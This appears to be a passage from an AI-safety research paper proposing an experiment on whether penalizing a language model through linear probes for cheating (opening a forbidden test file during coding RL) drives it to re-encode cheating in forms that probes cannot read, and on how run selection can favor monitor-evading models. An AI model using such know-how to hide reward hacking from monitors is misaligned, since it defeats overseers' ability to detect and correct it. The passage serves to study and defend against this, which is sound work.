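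Selecting among training runs can only keep a nonlinear code that arose some other way, and it is much weaker than gradient descent. Picking the best of 100 runs provides at most about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), while training adjusts billions of weights over thousands of steps. Selection is still dangerous because it can favor models that evade any monitor the developer looks at, including nonlinear probes and detectors kept out of training. Developers who adjust rewards or settings each time a monitor flags cheating apply the same pressure more gradually, and Fel and colleagues list this among the threats that existing training methods pose.

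### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiments so far test the five claims in different systems. A decisive experiment would make all five true in one large model, then see what gradient descent does.

The task has to reward the unwanted behaviour more than its alternative. For example, a model could learn programming by reinforcement on problems, about half of which it can solve honestly, while having access to a forbidden file that contains the tests. Opening the file is easy to record, so there would be reliable labels for refitting the probes on every version of the model. This avoids the main difficulty with hidden goals, but provides less evidence about them.

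The researchers would train one group of models without a penalty, one with a penalty whose gradient passes through a linear probe, and one with a projection. They would refit the probe and the projection after every update. A fourth group, penalized along a random direction, would be a second control. The projection isn't a realistic training method, but it blocks the linear form most strongly, so failing to find a nonlinear code there would be informative. The researchers should run the training for as long as a real reinforcement-learning phase and check that the text stays coherent and the activations keep a normal length.

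At regular checkpoints, the researchers would refit a linear probe and a quadratic one, and test a linear probe at the next few layers. They would also apply a new linear erasure and count how often the model still cheats. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. They recommend also reporting how much of the variation in the activations the concept explains compared with the most it could explain, whether that part of the variation lies along the activations' main directions, and whether the probe transfers to new conditions. All three would help distinguish a surviving linear code from a readout that any rich set of features would allow.

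| Cheating during training | Refitted linear probe | Quadratic probe's gain | Cheating after a new linear erasure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | | | | Dropping the behaviour was easier |
| Continues | As good as without a penalty | As without a penalty | Falls | Re-encoding at most |
| Continues | Much worse | Larger than without a penalty | Continues | Training pushed the concept out of linear form |
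| Continues | Much worse | As without a penalty | Continues | The model uses a code that neither probe can read |

The result in the last row would be the most worrying and the hardest to confirm, since a badly fitted quadratic probe gives the same result. Planting an artificial product code, as in the section on testing, would help tell the two cases apart.

An academic group could run the first experiments on an open model with 8 billion parameters. Testing each kind of block (penalty and projection) with and without an anchor, and with adapters or full training, gives eight settings, or 24 runs with three seeds each. The results would show which of the untested differences matters. Repeating the two or three most revealing settings on progressively larger models would show whether the nonlinear code appears sooner or later as models grow. The final step, a full-length training run on a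 frontier model, would need a developer's cooperation. Fel and colleagues call it an open question whether their own mostly favourable results would hold at that scale.
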